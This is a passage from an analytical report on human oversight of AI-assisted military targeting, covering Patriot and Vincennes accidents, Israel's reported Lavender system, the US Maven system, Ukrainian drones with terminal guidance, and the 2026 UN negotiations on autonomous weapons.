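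However, accidents can also lead commanders to demand more human judgement, at least for a time. The Air Force took away Patriot's authority to fire after the second shoot-down, and Crist had the "assumed enemy" instruction corrected. Limited human control may also be enough for a gun that fires at missiles over open sea. Bode and Watts's argument is strongest against states that cite such guns as proof that people can supervise weapons in crowded airspace.

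### Unrecorded successes and the allocation of blame

Accident reports cannot establish how often supervision works, because a crew that correctly holds its fire rarely prompts an inquiry. Fogarty's report mentions a few such cases only in passing, and few people outside the Navy would have heard of them if the airliner had not been shot down. The day before the shootdown, USS Halsey warned off an Iranian F-14 without firing. On the morning of the shootdown, the Vincennes challenged an Iranian patrol aircraft, whose crew answered that they would keep away.

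Hawley counts 11 Patriot engagements in the 2003 campaign, two of which destroyed friendly aircraft. That share, nearly one in five, is alarming, but it leaves out the friendly aircraft that crews tracked and did not fire on, and 11 engagements are too few to estimate the usual rate well.

Inquiries also depend on which records survive. The Vincennes tapes did not record how the captain and his adviser had set their displays, so nobody can be sure what the displays showed. Memory was little help, as one sailor remembered the plane at 7,800 feet, an altitude it reached only as it fell after the missiles had struck. The ship's own report to headquarters gave the same figure. In his first public account, Crowe also described the plane as diving, at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Without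 the tapes, the official history might still describe the airliner as diving at the ship.

Investigators may also find it easier to blame a person than a design or an instruction. In the F/A-18 case, the Army's board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not aborted the missile after launch. Hawley thought this unfair because the board judged him in hindsight and he had done what the Army trained him to do. Theories that operators absorb blame for machines would predict such a finding.

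Fogarty's inquiry into the Vincennes shootdown found no negligence by anyone in the Navy and held that Iran shared responsibility. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reports that the Pentagon faulted one officer for not checking what he told the captain. A memorandum published with Fogarty's report orders the withdrawal of an administrative censure. Fogarty was investigating his own organisation, as he was a senior officer at Central Command, whose forces had issued the "assumed enemy" instruction. An inquiry of this kind may protect both individuals and the institution, leaving nobody accountable for the deaths.

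ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper by an American advocacy group, argues that attention should shift from operators to designers. It says that brittleness and opacity are design problems and that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a weapon is in service, so the military should certify systems before it awards contracts. Patriot's broad missile criteria and the missing altitude on the Aegis screens support the point about design. The claim that conditions are largely fixed once a weapon is in service is overstated, because the Army could have narrowed the criteria for Iraq, loaded the Mode 1 codes or waited for the battery's communications equipment before giving the battery authority to fire, all without building a new weapon.

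## Reports on human review of targets in recent wars

Fogarty could check the Vincennes crew's memories against the ship's data tapes, but outsiders studying how staffs review targets found by software must rely mostly on unnamed officers, military statements and companies that sell the equipment. Although these accounts conflict, they give some idea of what reviewers looked at and how long they took.

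### Lavender in Gaza

Lavender is an Israeli system that reportedly scores the residents of Gaza by how likely they are to be militants. The best-known account of it is +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation with its sister publication Local Call. It relies on six unnamed intelligence officers who served in the war that followed Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023. They said that Lavender learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then searched surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million people for the same characteristics. It gave nearly everyone a score from 1 to 100, and people above a threshold became potential targets.

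According to the officers, an attack on a supposed junior militant then went through these steps.

1. An officer checked that the person Lavender had marked was a man.
2. Tracking programs, one of them called "Where's Daddy?", alerted a targeting officer when he seemed to be at home.
3. Staff considered how many civilians the strike might kill and chose a bomb, usually an unguided one.
4. The air force bombed the house.

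A senior officer, whom +972 calls B., said he spent about 20 seconds on the first step and did dozens of these checks a day. He listened for whether the voice was a man's. The two groups have no women in their military wings, so a woman's voice meant that Lavender had probably made a mistake. He said he had "zero added value as a human". Officers did not have to ask why Lavender had marked someone or look at the raw intelligence. The army allowed this about two weeks into the war, after staff checked several hundred names by hand and found that 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas.

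Checking only that a target was male could not have caught most of the mistakes the officers described. B. said the most common error occurred when a militant gave his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man. That man would pass the check, as would a policeman, a civil defence worker or a man with the same name as a militant. More time would have helped only if officers had also looked at other evidence.

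The 10 per cent error rate is less reliable than it sounds, because it came from one internal sample and the score threshold kept changing. B. said that on days without enough targets, officers attacked people with lower scores, more of whom had presumably been misidentified. Another source said that the training data counted civil defence workers as Hamas operatives. If the people checking the sample used an equally loose definition, they would have missed some errors.

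The officers said that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people at its peak. Their account is disputed, and nobody has established that officers reviewed every name. If each name received 20 seconds, the review would take about 206 hours, which ten officers working eight hours a day could finish in less than three days. Half an hour for each name would take 18,500 hours, or a little over three weeks for a hundred analysts working the same hours. An army willing to wait could therefore probably have spent much longer than 20 seconds on each name.

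It is also unclear how long the practice lasted. One officer said the mass bombing of junior militants stopped after a week or two, mainly to save bombs. Other sources said the army approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists only after about two weeks.

B. partly defended the system, saying he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. This is close to Arkin's argument that machines do not take revenge. But B. also described the atmosphere as vindictive and the rules as very lenient, and people in that state of mind still decided how low to set the threshold and how many civilians a strike was allowed to kill. Two sources said that in the first weeks the army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

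### The Israeli military's denial

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) deny that software chose targets. Their statement *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (IDF, 2024), updated in October 2026, describes Lavender as a database that cross-references existing intelligence. According to the statement, an analyst must identify each target, and a person's presence in the database is not sufficient grounds for doing so. An authorised intelligence officer must then approve the target, and an operational commander decides whether to strike after an individual assessment of the expected civilian harm. UPI (2024) reports that a military spokesman said the database is not a list of people eligible for attack. UPI counters that Israel claims the right to attack any Hamas target, so a database of supposed Hamas members would in effect be a list of potential targets.

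Most of the IDF statement is about what the rules require, whereas the officers described what they did. Both accounts could be accurate if commanders let staff skip a step that the directives required. The statement gives no figures for how long analysts spent on a target or how many names they rejected.

The IDF told the Guardian that it has no AI system for picking out militants or predicting who might be one. But +972 obtained footage of a 2023 lecture by "Col. Yoav", who headed the data science and AI centre of the intelligence unit 8200. He described a system that ranks people by their similarity to known militants, with staff setting the threshold. He added that people make the final decisions, so his lecture contradicts the denial about prediction but not the claim about human approval.

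### Later investigations

Some later evidence does not depend on the officers. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) drew partly on material that the Israeli military had put online, apparently by mistake. According to *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026), Human Rights Watch found military publications describing ways to link people to armed groups through shared chat groups or frequent changes of phone and address. It cautioned that Lavender's inputs were not fully known. If Lavender uses such signs, it could mark people who had changed phones or moved because of the war.

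TRT World's *How Israeli military’s AI is marking Gaza children, civilians for death* summarises a Washington Post investigation suggesting that the army did more to check some targets than listen for a male voice. Soldiers said that the army photographed people in their homes and used facial recognition to compare them with suspects in Lavender's database. This could reveal that a suspect's phone had passed to his brother, because the face would not match. It would not help a policeman wrongly listed as a militant, because the photograph would confirm only that he was the man on the list.

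The same summary describes software that counted active mobile phones before the bombing of 50 buildings in northern Gaza. If the count suggested that less than a quarter of the population remained, the bombing could go ahead. Soldiers said that the software did not account for phones that were switched off, children without phones or areas with a poor signal. An officer who saw only the percentage could not have noticed these omissions.

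Yuval Abraham, who reported the Lavender story for +972, presented further claims in *NAZA*, a September 2026 documentary he made with Rachel Szor. According to The Times of Israel's *NAZA’s claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave*, one interviewee put Lavender's error rate at 15 per cent and said that it had attributed 60,000 to 70,000 phone numbers to Hamas members. These figures do not necessarily contradict the earlier ones, because one person can have several phones and the threshold changed. The interviewee also said that a strike based on Lavender's analysis killed an elderly woman and her family. If she was the person Lavender had marked, either nobody checked that the target was a man or the check failed.

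The Times of Israel criticises the film for giving no date, place or second source for that strike, and for not asking the IDF to respond before release. Although 24 people appear in it, they discuss different subjects, so viewers cannot tell how many support any one claim. The criticism is fair. Because Abraham worked on both investigations, the film is also not fully independent confirmation of the first one.

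In its response to the film, reported by Fabian in *‘Distorted, misleading, and disingenuous’*, the IDF argues that most of the interviewees knew only the first stages of the process, before planners, legal advisers and commanders became involved. This is its best argument, and an intelligence officer like B. may indeed not have known what happened to a name after he passed it on. The IDF also denies ever automatically authorising strikes that put a fixed number of civilians at risk.

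Later reviewers can correct a mistaken identity only if they recheck who the target is. B. said that after his check, permission to bomb depended on an assessment of collateral damage. Someone making that assessment counts the people around the target and may assume that the target was identified correctly. The IDF say that the relevant professionals also receive the intelligence on the target. Records of how often those professionals rejected someone as the wrong person would do much to settle the dispute.

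### From detection to approval in Maven

The US military's Maven Smart System is better documented, though mostly from exercises. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a CSET study, describes how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. The process works roughly as follows.

1. Maven gathers images and other data from military and commercial sensors.
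2. Computer vision highlights images that may show a target, and intelligence analysts review them.
3. The staff confirm what and where the object is, remove anything that is not a lawful target, and rank the rest.
4. They match each target with a munition and a unit that can fire it.
5. The chain of command approves or refuses the strike.
6. After the strike, analysts examine the damage.

People make at least two judgements, one about what the image shows and one about whether to attack. An analyst looking at the image can see whether an object Maven labelled a tank is actually a tractor. She is less likely to notice a tank, or an ambulance beside it, in an image that Maven did not highlight.

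Probasco reports that the corps used about 20 people to match the performance of the targeting cell in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 people and which many regard as the most efficient in US history. But this compares an exercise with a war, and it concerns efficiency, so it does not establish that the small cell would catch as many mistakes.

Army leaders want firing units to be able to make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If a cell of 20 divided them equally and each decision needed only one person, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. C4ISRNET quotes another version of the goal from CSET, in which the system and soldiers help "a commander" process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. If the commander personally considered each one, that would leave 3.6 seconds per decision. C4ISRNET also cites an Army officer who says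 that a "target pass" now takes less than a minute, but none of these figures is a measured time for checking a target.

Probasco's most useful evidence on accuracy is an anecdote about soldiers who noticed that an algorithm was performing worse as the weather changed and worked with the developers to improve it. This shows that users can recognise a machine's weakness when they see the images and can reach the engineers. It also supports part of Schwarz's worry about training, because users had to keep up with changes the developers made in 90-day cycles.

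The Pentagon has since decided to make Maven a formal programme, according to CSET's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026). Some documented uses of Maven have little to do with targeting. For example, DefenseScoop describes an intelligence battalion of the 82nd Airborne Division that has built tools in Maven to combine data on personnel and equipment. Klare reports that officers supposedly reviewed every target in the 2026 war on Iran, but the report does not establish what they checked or for how long.

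### Drones that finish the attack alone

In Ukraine, pilots of first-person-view (FPV) drones steer by live video from the drone's camera and can often see the target. Radio jamming can cut the link before the drone reaches the target, so manufacturers have added terminal guidance, which tracks the target in the camera image and steers the drone for the last part of the flight.

There is good evidence that both sides have used such guidance, though not always successfully. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes a video feed that Russians intercepted from a Ukrainian drone, which locked on to its target and continued after losing the signal. Footage recorded by an opponent is better evidence than a sales video, though it shows only one attack. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) describes footage from January 2024 in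 which a Russian Lancet-3 locked on to an armoured vehicle but swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. It adds that both armies struggled with such systems in 2024 and early 2025 and turned to drones controlled through fibre-optic cables, which do not need a radio link.

The newsletter Trench Art says the technology came into large-scale use on Ukrainian FPV drones in 2025 and on longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026. RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, says Russian jamming had not kept pace with AI-guided drones by mid-2026.

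Reports of how well automated guidance works often come from people with a product to promote. RBC-Ukraine, citing Le Monde, reports that a Ukrainian guidance module called TFL-1 takes over for the last 400 to 500 metres, and that all of its first ten test launches hit their targets. Ten hits are encouraging but prove little about reliability, since a module that hits 75 per cent of the time would hit every target in about one of every 18 sets of ten launches. The manufacturer TAF Drones says, according to the Kyiv Post, that its module completes the strike "Alone. Without you." The module was not yet in mass production when TAF made this claim, so the claim is not a report of combat use.

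With a module like TFL-1, the pilot makes the last human decision when he chooses an object on the screen and locks on to it. At an assumed speed of 100 kilometres an hour, the drone needs 14 to 18 seconds to cover the remaining distance. If the link fails, the pilot cannot stop the drone when a civilian walks up to the target vehicle, but he has no less control than a gunner whose shell is already in the air. Because he has selected the target, the drone is not an autonomous weapon under the Red Cross definition, as long as it pursues that target. But a machine can lose the object a person has chosen and hit another, as the case of the Lancet and the debris pile shows.

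Analysts broadly agree that people still choose the targets. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* finds that Ukrainian systems typically do not find, select and attack targets entirely by themselves. In Euromaidan Press's *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, an expert says that Russian operators still choose the target before the drone pursues it.

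The human role in choosing targets is less certain for Ukraine's long-range drones. *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) gives a ministry's description of a drone that navigates by comparing the ground below with stored satellite images. On the final approach, onboard software takes over from manual guidance and analyses live video to identify military equipment. If the software only finds a particular radar that planners have picked, a person has selected the target. If it may attack any equipment of the right kind, the last human decision comes earlier, when someone sets the area and type of target, and the drone is more like Harpy. A News notes that public information does not always establish how far people were involved in individual attacks.

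### Pace and independent evidence

| | Lavender, by the officers' account | Maven, in exercises | FPV drone with terminal guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer checks | Whether the person is a man | Whether the image shows a valid target | What the live video shows |
| Time | About 20 seconds | Goal of 1,000 decisions an hour | Until the pilot locks on |
| Source of the pace | Mostly commanders | Mostly commanders, sometimes a moving target | Jamming and moving targets |
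| Evidence independent of the software | Available, but officers did not have to use it | The image, though software highlighted it | The video, until the link fails |

Little of the time pressure in Gaza came from the targets. Officers had to decide whether to bomb a man while he was at home, which might be only that night, but they could have checked his identity on any earlier day. B. said that superiors shouted at his unit to bring more targets. Another source said he once added about 1,200 names to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. Political leaders may have added to the pressure. TRT Haber's *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze'deki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale getirdi*, a Turkish state media report on a later +972 investigation, states that when Prime Minister Netanyahu was told 48 hours into the war that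 the army had hit 1,500 targets, he asked why it had not hit 5,000.

Israel could cite the risk that fighters would attack its soldiers each day a strike was delayed. That risk is a serious reason to strike a missile squad quickly, but a weak reason to rush strikes on people whom an officer called "garbage targets" because they mattered so little to the fighting.

The FPV pilot works under more pressure from the enemy, but he may be in the best position to judge because he sees the target himself and doesn't rely on a score to identify it. The officer checking Lavender's names could have consulted other intelligence, but commanders had told him he didn't have to. His check was the weakest of the three in the table, and the speed of the target did the least to justify it.

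### Where the saved time went

Armed forces argue that software gives people more time to think. The IDF say that organising data faster lets staff concentrate on assessment, verification and decisions. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence institute RUSI, accepts that combining many reports by machine could in theory make analysts' decisions much more accurate. Software can free up analysts' time, but commanders decide whether they spend it judging each case more carefully or handling more cases. Suppose an analyst needs an hour to collect the records on a suspect and 20 minutes to judge them, and software cuts the collection to five minutes. In an eight-hour day, she could spend 75 minutes judging each case and still finish six, or keep to 20 minutes and finish 19.

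The Israeli military seems to have used much of the gain in speed to produce more targets. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* reports that Aviv Kochavi, the military's former chief, said it used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that in May 2021 a machine produced 100 in one day. The machine was Habsora ("the Gospel"), which suggests buildings rather than people as targets. Kochavi was counting targets, not strikes. A team producing 50 targets a year has about a week for each, while a team producing 100 a day has just over 14 minutes, even if it works around the clock. In the war that began in 2023, according to the NZ Herald, the military used Habsora to refill a list of targets that was running low, which let the bombing continue at the same pace.

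In the Maven exercises, the gain went mainly into a smaller staff. A cell of 200 would still have been a tenth of the size of the one in 2003, and at 1,000 decisions an hour it would have allowed 12 minutes of one person's time for each decision instead of 72 seconds. An army may have good reasons to keep a headquarters small, since a large one is easier for an enemy to find. But if it uses the whole saving to cut staff and speed up decisions, it cannot also claim that the saving gives people more time for judgement.

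The argument may be partly right, since automating the work on junior targets could have left staff more hours to check senior commanders. One Israeli officer thought that only senior commanders were worth verifying by hand. Even so, B. recalled a strike on a battalion commander that his unit expected to kill more than 100 civilians. The extra hours could make the staff surer that they had the right man, but did not protect the people living around him.

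## Rules that require human control and whether they could secure it

Commanders decided how much time and evidence officers would have for checking Lavender's names. An international rule could limit that choice, and in September 2026 a UN group of governmental experts agreed on what such a rule might contain. The group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols already cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The group's report is not binding, but it contains the wording on human control that the treaty's members could all accept.

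### From the December draft to the September report

The experts had been revising a common draft since 2024. The table compares the version of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), with the report they adopted on 4 September 2026. The right-hand column relies on Human Rights Watch, on statements by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, who chairs the group, and on EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), in which the legal scholar Aurel Sari quotes the new definition.

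| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Report of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
| Weapons covered | Those that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention, whether or not anyone dies | Those capable of doing so "in a way that results in loss of life" |
| Legal yardstick | International law, in particular the law of war | International law applicable in armed conflict |
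| Ethics | "Due regard for ethical considerations" | Removed |
| Design and development | States must take the rules into account in both | References removed |
| Manufacture and transfer | States shall refrain from both if a weapon cannot be used lawfully | Removed |

Human Rights Watch may be too pessimistic in reading the new legal standard as the law of war alone. When In den Bosch presented the report a week later, he used the wider phrase from the table, according to a transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Norway's delegate had argued that similar wording would include human rights law wherever it applies in war.

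The reversed word order in the first row took up much of the final week. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine transcript of one session, records why. Israel thought "human judgment and control" suggested that somebody must control the weapon throughout its operation. Pakistan feared that "control and human judgment" might allow a machine to supply the control, because "human" would not apply to "control". That risk is probably small, since the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, which disliked many of the late changes, said the draft of 3 September still recognised that people exercise the control.

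The definition covers weapons that attack without an operator's intervention, so software that only recommends targets falls outside it. heise online's *Verhandlungen über Killer-Roboter* notes that this omits AI target selection of the kind Israel used in Gaza. The report would not help the people described in the last section, who approve names from Lavender or images in Maven, although the evidence of hurried review is strongest for those systems.

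According to a United Nations transcript, In den Bosch also recorded an understanding about weapons sent against a "specific group of targets", such as one formation the attackers have identified. The definition apparently excludes these weapons, but it does cover a weapon that chooses its own targets within a category, such as the munition hunting "military vehicles" near a town.

For covered weapons, the December draft said that states should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, and keep the weapon from significantly changing its own mission through learning. States should also ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it can destroy or disable itself. Because of the "and/or", a state could follow all of these measures without giving anyone a way to intervene.

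Delegates disagreed about whether such measures were duties. Canada and Israel regarded them as tools to use where they suited the circumstances. The Red Cross replied that they were already a minimum and would become meaningless if states treated them as optional. The Red Cross, Norway and Nigeria also asked the chair to restore the limit on the number of engagements, which he had dropped from his latest proposal. Norway argued that a weapon's results are more likely to match what the commander intended if it needs fresh permission after a set number of attacks.

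The draft of 3 September added the words "as feasible" to the paragraph on the factors people should consider. According to the United Nations transcript for that day, Sri Lanka objected that commanders could then call human checks unfeasible whenever fighting became intense. That fear is realistic, because a force that sends one reviewer more targets than he has time to check could call checking them all unfeasible, even though the cause was its own failure to provide more reviewers.

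### What the deleted terms would have given an operator

Human Rights Watch also lists four terms that states removed: predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The terms were not in the December draft but appeared in a later one. Objections to the paragraph led in den Bosch to take out explainability on 3 September, and the other three were gone by the time the group adopted the report. A speaker from Nottingham University had proposed definitions for all four, which make it easier to see how each would have helped an operator or commander.

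Predictability means that people can reliably anticipate what the weapon will do under foreseeable conditions. Commanders need it most, because they cannot set sensible limits for a weapon if they don't know what it will attack.

Operators need to know a weapon's reliability, the probability that it works correctly, to judge how far to trust it. Holbrook's participants did not have this figure.

Explainability means people can understand the weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour. It is meant to help operators like Schwarz's, who cannot tell whether the software reacted to the crates, the road or a phone. It is the least certain of the four remedies, because a poor explanation can increase misplaced trust.

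Traceability means recording a system's inputs and outputs so that someone can later reconstruct what happened. The records don't help an operator during an attack, but they help investigators find mistakes, which has to happen before operators can learn from them. For example, investigators could correct the Vincennes crew's memories only because the ship had recorded its data.

None of the four would have given an operator more time. Even with the four removed, in den Bosch says, the report still requires that people can understand a weapon's use and expected effects. This is weaker than requiring reliability, which testers can express as an error rate and compare with a limit. A commander can sincerely claim to understand a weapon without knowing how often it mistakes a bulldozer for a tank.

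### Constant control and control beforehand

On the last day, Türkiye's delegate said for the record that the references to control and human judgment create no new legal standard. He added that nobody should read them "as requiring constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. In his view, a weapon may act by itself within mission limits that a person authorised beforehand.

Several supporters of stricter rules agree with most of this exception, although it sounds large. The Red Cross told the group that the law requires people to control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a particular attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon itself directly. Norway also said that human control need not be constant or direct. The phrase "context-appropriate" had left the point open. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair once asked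 delegates whether it meant that people could exercise control before the weapon selected a target.

The disagreement is about human control after a weapon is activated. Ireland had proposed that people must remain able to act on their judgment throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore argued for a weaker requirement because, in air defence against threats that arrive within seconds, a person would probably lack the "cognitive ability or the capacity to intervene meaningfully".

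Norway had the better answer. It said that a judgment before activation will sometimes be enough, but that the law also requires constant care for civilians, and therefore a new judgment when circumstances change. People must be able to apply that judgment to the weapon whenever the law requires it. A crew defending a ship on the open sea may never have to make a new judgment, but the commander of the munition near the town has to make one when the market opens, and needs a way to act on it.

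Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the United States wanted more flexibility in the passages on human judgment, and that both the US and Russia prefer national guidelines to binding international rules. Pakistan's delegate said that under the American proposal, people would give effect to their judgments through direct or indirect control, including measures taken before use. He welcomed that idea but warned against reducing the duty to one of care and diligence alone. A diligent commander would then meet the duty whatever the weapon could do.

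Russia went further a week later. It accepted that human control helps ensure compliance with the law, but said each state should decide the forms and methods of that control. Under that rule, an outsider could hardly show that a state had too little control, because the state would have chosen the standard.

### The American standard

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon issued it in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Sari (2026), a working paper, still cites the 2023 version, although the Pentagon's research chief has called for an update.

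"Appropriate" has no fixed meaning, and the American government has defended this by arguing that the right amount of judgment depends on the weapon and its use. The directive does not require a person to approve each attack. A commander may satisfy it by deciding where, when and against what to use a weapon, an approach close to the case for prior constraints. The directive also requires realistic testing, trained operators and interfaces they can understand. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its users intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further instructions. Senior officials must review some kinds of autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, though the deputy secretary can waive most of that review in an urgent case.

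The directive's guidance on testing and interfaces is useful and would have helped the Patriot crews. Its weakness is that its standard for a weapon is whether it does what its users intend. The munition sent to hunt "military vehicles" near a town for 12 hours would meet the condition on time and area, as long as the commander intended it to search that area for that long. Only the word "appropriate" could rule out this use, and the department that wants to use the weapon decides what the word means. The directive is also internal policy, which the Pentagon can change without asking Congress or any other country.

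### Two more years without a decision on legal force

In November 2026 the convention's members met in Geneva for a review conference, held about every five years. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The members decide by consensus, so any one of the 128 could have blocked the proposal.

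The members instead gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature, according to Anews. The United States had asked for five years, heise online reports. A binding protocol remains possible. The mandate uses "develop" because some delegations rejected the word "negotiate", as the conference's president explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

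States gave several reasons for resisting binding rules. Israel considers the existing law of war sufficient for any autonomous weapon. Russia says it has seen no convincing case for new restrictions and expects these weapons to reduce the harm war does. Türkiye does not belong to Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that sets out many of the duties towards civilians, and does not want new rules to bind it to that treaty's obligations. It also wants to protect its arms industry's research and source code. Israel worried that a ban on self-modification would prevent lawful software updates. Some of these are fair objections to the drafting that states could resolve with better wording. Self-interest is also a reason. Human Rights Watch observed in 2021 that the states blocking negotiations were investing heavily in military AI.

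In a working paper for the final session, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) proposes adding two firm limits to the group's text. It would ban autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly, and confine the rest to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, which are objectives because of what they are. A school where soldiers are sleeping is an objective only because they are using it, and it becomes civilian again when they leave. The ICRC told the group that a weapon limited to objectives by nature is much less likely to strike something that has become civilian by the time of the attack.

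These limits suit what is known about operators because they do not depend on anyone noticing a mistake in the last few seconds. They also take into account that physical features are a weak guide to who is a fighter. A commander would still need to limit the area and time of use, since a tank can stand beside a clinic. The ICRC also wants to keep the draft's prohibition on using these weapons when people cannot anticipate and limit their effects.

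An instrument's requirements matter more to operators than whether it is binding. A treaty that required only "control and human judgment" would bind states to a phrase that Norway and Israel already interpret differently. The ICRC's limits would improve practice even if they were voluntary, as long as armed forces followed them.

### Which safeguard repairs which limit

The table matches six safeguards to the problems they address. It uses the evidence from earlier sections, much of it from simulators and online tasks.

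| Safeguard | What it can repair | What it cannot repair | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior constraints | Lack of time during an attack | Ignorance of who will be there hours later; a badly chosen category | Good reasons but no trials; the "assumed enemy" instruction before the Vincennes shootdown shows how a broad category fails |
| Minimum review time | Haste imposed by commanders | Missing information; an attack seconds away | People copied more flawed AI advice under time pressure (Swaroop and colleagues) |
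| Cap on targets per reviewer | Queues and overload | Misplaced trust in the machine | Operators did worse when busy more than 70 per cent of the time (studies cited by Cummings and Mitchell) |
| Independent evidence | Errors that the software's own output conceals | Errors in every source; reviewers who do not look | The Vincennes and Tornado inquiries |
| Training | Some acceptance of wrong recommendations | Missed alerts; ignorance about a particular target | Students taught about the errors followed about a third fewer wrong instructions (Skitka) |
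| Ban on some uses | Situations in which nobody could judge well | Poor control in the uses still allowed | No direct test; inferred from the limits of the other five |

A minimum review time would constrain an army more than it seems to. If a rule required five minutes for each target, an army that wanted to reach the American goal of 1,000 decisions an hour would need 5,000 minutes of review every hour. That would take 84 reviewers working without pause, or about 120 if each were busy no more than 70 per cent of the time. Under the same rule, the cell of 20 in the Maven exercises could review at most 240 targets an hour. The army would have to hire more reviewers or slow down, and either would strengthen human control.

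The reviewer could still leave the picture open for five minutes while thinking about something else. A minimum review time therefore needs to be paired with a requirement to check independent evidence. A rule might forbid an attack on a person unless someone has confirmed his identity from a source that the software did not use. The check for a male voice would have failed that rule, however long it took. Commanders can usually delay a planned strike long enough to meet the requirement. A ship's crew with eight seconds left can meet it only by arranging the second source beforehand.

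The December draft provides for training, constraints set in advance and some prohibitions. It also asks states to prevent and mitigate automation bias "as much as possible", but does not suggest how. It does not set a minimum review time, cap a reviewer's workload or require independent evidence. States have written fairly detailed limits on the weapon but hardly any on the conditions in which people supervise it. Those conditions are harder to check from outside, but an armed force's own inspectors could check them from its logs.

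### Rules that make weak control respectable

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 policies, which concern public administration more than war. He found that they rely on people to catch an algorithm's mistakes, although research suggests that people cannot do so reliably. He argues that the promise of a human check also lets an agency adopt a system that would otherwise look too dangerous. When the system fails, the agency and the company that built it can blame the employee who was supposed to be watching it.

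The argument is easy to apply to weapons. A government can describe Lavender or Maven as under human control because somebody approves each target, and the public may accept a system it would reject without that approval. Human Rights Watch similarly warned in 2021 that voluntary measures would pave the way for widespread use of autonomous weapons.

Green would keep human oversight, but before agencies used an algorithm, he would make them show that its use is appropriate and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, all open to public review. An armed force could meet much of that demand by planting errors in exercises and reporting how many its reviewers caught. It would object to publishing the results, with some reason, because an enemy could exploit them, but a parliamentary committee could examine them in private. Green's evidence concerns people who check individual outputs,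 so it gives much more reason to doubt oversight by a reviewer of Maven's targets than by a commander who limits a weapon to 20 minutes over open sea.

A person assigned to control an autonomous weapon may become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone." *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) argues that an operator can absorb the blame for an accident and so protect the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of its cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. Much of the public discussion concerned the pilots' errors, although automation had left them with little practice for the situation they suddenly faced.

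The Patriot director whom a board wanted to reprimand fits her description well, but operators do not always take the blame. The Navy's inquiry found none of the Vincennes's officers negligent. The wording of the UN texts could make it more likely that operators are blamed. The December draft stated that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines" and extended it over the weapon's whole life cycle, which would include its designers. The references to design and development are now gone, which will make it easier to blame the users.

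A defender of formal duties can reply that even a weak duty changes what people can prove and refuse. If an officer must examine the evidence for each target, the force needs a log of what he opened, for how long and what he decided. A supervisor who found 1,000 approvals and no refusals in that log would know that something was wrong. The duty also lets the officer cite a rule, instead of his own unease, to refuse when a superior presses for more targets. And it makes the commander liable for setting a pace at which nobody could comply.

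This reply is good when the duty is specific. An officer cannot easily invoke "control and human judgment" against an order, since his commander can answer that the judgment took place earlier, at headquarters. Records also have to exist and reach someone outside the unit, and states deleted traceability, among other terms. A log showing that 20 seconds were spent on each name in Gaza would not have saved a man who was carrying his brother's phone, but it would have given a court better evidence than an unnamed officer's word against the army's denial. It would also have been evidence against the people who allowed such short reviews, as well as the person who carried them out.
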